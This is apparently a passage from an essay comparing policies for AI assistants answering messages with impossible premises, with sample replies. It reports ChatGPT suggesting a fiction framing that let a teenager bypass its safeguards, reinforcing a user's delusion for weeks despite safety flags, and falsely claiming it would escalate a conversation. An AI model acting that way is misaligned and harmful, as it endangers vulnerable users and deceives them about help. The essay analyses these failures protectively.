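| Always flag | Adds physics the parent doesn't need | Corrects the mistake | Corrects the belief, but may lecture a novelist |
| Always screen | Insults nearly everyone | Asks about sleep before mentioning relativity | May help the few who are ill, but puzzles the rest |
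| Graded | Answers the question | Corrects the mistake, then advises | States the fact and asks about the frame |

A rule of always engaging is easier to defend than it appears from the lawsuits. It never insults anyone, and on the earlier estimates about 99 in 100 messages that mention an impossible machine show no sign of illness. But it also fails people who are well. An inventor who has dropped a minus sign and gets a long reply about patents may quit a paid job just as a deluded person would, and honest mistakes may be more common than delusions.

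Always pointing out that a scenario is impossible protects that inventor, but it also means giving a physics lesson to every parent who asks about teleporters. The policy fails worse with someone whose belief no longer responds to evidence, because a sentence about relativity will do little for them and the assistant has nothing else to offer.

Screening everyone would reach some people whom both of these policies miss. For message A, though, it would do more harm than engaging with everybody. Suppose again that a needless question does 1 unit of harm, a missed case does 1,000, and 0.03% of senders are ill. For every 1,000 senders, engaging with everybody does 300 units of harm on average, while questioning everybody does almost 1,000, even if the question always helps those who are ill. People would also learn what the questions were for, and those who expected a chatbot to doubt their sanity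 could leave out their sleepless nights or switch to a chatbot that doesn't ask.

The graded policy avoids the obvious mistakes but requires more judgment. The assistant has to decide whether the writer believes the premise, whether anything real depends on it and whether there are other signs of illness. If it gets each of these right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Two users who send the same message might get quite different replies without knowing why. A rule such as "always flag" would at least be predictable, and a company could easily check whether its model followed it.

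That calculation exaggerates the damage, because many errors hardly change the reply. If an assistant mistakes a hobbyist for a deluded person, or the reverse, it should still tell the writer of message B in its first reply that the drive can't work and that they should keep the job. Developers should start by testing for the errors that matter most, which are mistaking a sincere plan for fiction and mistaking fiction for a sign of illness.

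People can also exploit a policy that depends on how a request is framed. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards by saying that his questions were for a story. ChatGPT had itself suggested this as an acceptable reason. An assistant that asks "Is this for a novel?" can likewise show the user which answer will get past its safeguards.

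The best protection against false claims that a scenario is fictional is to limit what those claims let a user get. A user's answer should decide what kind of help they get, but it should never excuse help that would be harmful in real life. For example, someone who falsely says the device in message C belongs to a novel would get advice on a scene about a guilty eavesdropper. They might still read that advice as a coded confirmation, so the assistant should keep referring to "your character".

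Users may also ask an assistant in advance not to disagree with them. According to a copy of the instructions for Claude's memory feature that circulated in October 2025, Claude must not apply saved preferences that discourage honest feedback, so a saved request never to question the drive would have no effect.

The most worrying objection is that grading may react too late. An assistant that waits for clear signs of illness may already have spent weeks reinforcing a belief. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of the conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, over nearly a month, that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore detect the problem, but ChatGPT continued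 as before.

When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. An assistant that starts addressing someone's welfare must not falsely claim to have called for help.

The assistant should correct the physics as soon as a real decision depends on the premise, which in message B means in the first reply. Doing this without waiting for signs of illness avoids much of the danger of reacting late. If Luthra is right about why corrections fade, early replies matter most. Once a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new chat may help, as Adler suggests, though the belief could carry over into it through saved memories.

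The graded policy still looks like the best of the four. It makes mistakes of every kind, but the most common ones should only leave somebody with an extra sentence to read or a short question to answer, while a policy of always engaging can lead to somebody losing a job or worse.

### Replies to the three messages

Under the graded policy, a reply to message A could be:

> It depends on whether the person who steps out on Mars is your child or a new child with the same memories. Nobody has settled that, and I wouldn't bet a child's life on it for a holiday. If your child were dying here and doctors on Mars had a cure, I think sending the child would be right, because there would be so little to lose. You could test your own view by asking whether it would be worse if the machine made the copy first and destroyed the original an hour later.

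This reply doesn't mention that teleporters are impossible. It takes a side, which the October 2025 Spec discourages on most moral questions. Constantin reports that the 2026 version allows the model to take a side when a user asks it to. A parent who asks whether something is wrong is arguably asking for that.

For message B:

> Keep your job for now. As far as physicists know, nothing can carry a ship past the speed of light, so a drive that seems nearly finished almost certainly has a mistake in it somewhere. Before you go to the navy or to investors, show the calculations to a physicist who has no stake in the project. Decide beforehand what result would make you give it up. What would that be? (If this is for a story, tell me about the inventor and I'll answer for them.)

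None of the advice assumes that the drive might work. The question at the end is useful to an honest inventor, and the answer helps the assistant judge how fixed the belief is. If the writer says that no result could change their mind, and that they resigned this morning after three nights without sleep, the next reply should be about them and not the drive.

For message C:

> No known device can pick up thoughts through a wall. The best decoders need a brain scanner or implanted electrodes, and the person's cooperation. Is this for a story, a gadget somebody sold you, or something you've been experiencing? If it's a story, I'd be glad to help you work out how guilty your character should feel. If it's happening to you, I'd like to know when it started and how you've been since.

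OpenAI would usually want a model to attempt an answer while it asks a clarifying question. Here the assistant withholds its moral verdict because someone who believes the scenario is real could take a verdict as confirmation. It also mentions the gadget, so that a person who has lost money to a fraud has an option besides saying they are writing a novel or are ill.

Now suppose that the parent in message A has talked about copies and survival for an hour. They then write that the man with the machine can see them on Friday, that their daughter is nervous, and that they don't know what to tell her. The assistant should reply along these lines:

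> I've been treating this as a thought experiment, and I need to stop. No such machine exists. Anything that destroys your daughter's body will kill her, and nobody will wake up on Mars. I said earlier that sending a child could be right, but that doesn't apply to anything real. Please don't take her on Friday. Is there another adult who can be with you both today? If someone is planning to do this to her, or you feel you might, call emergency services now.

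The assistant has to withdraw its earlier answer explicitly, because the parent can still read "I think sending them would be right," which now looks like permission. The assistant doesn't ask whether this is a story, because a parent who means it could answer "yes, a story" and keep the appointment. A novelist will say it's a story without being asked and will have lost only ten seconds.
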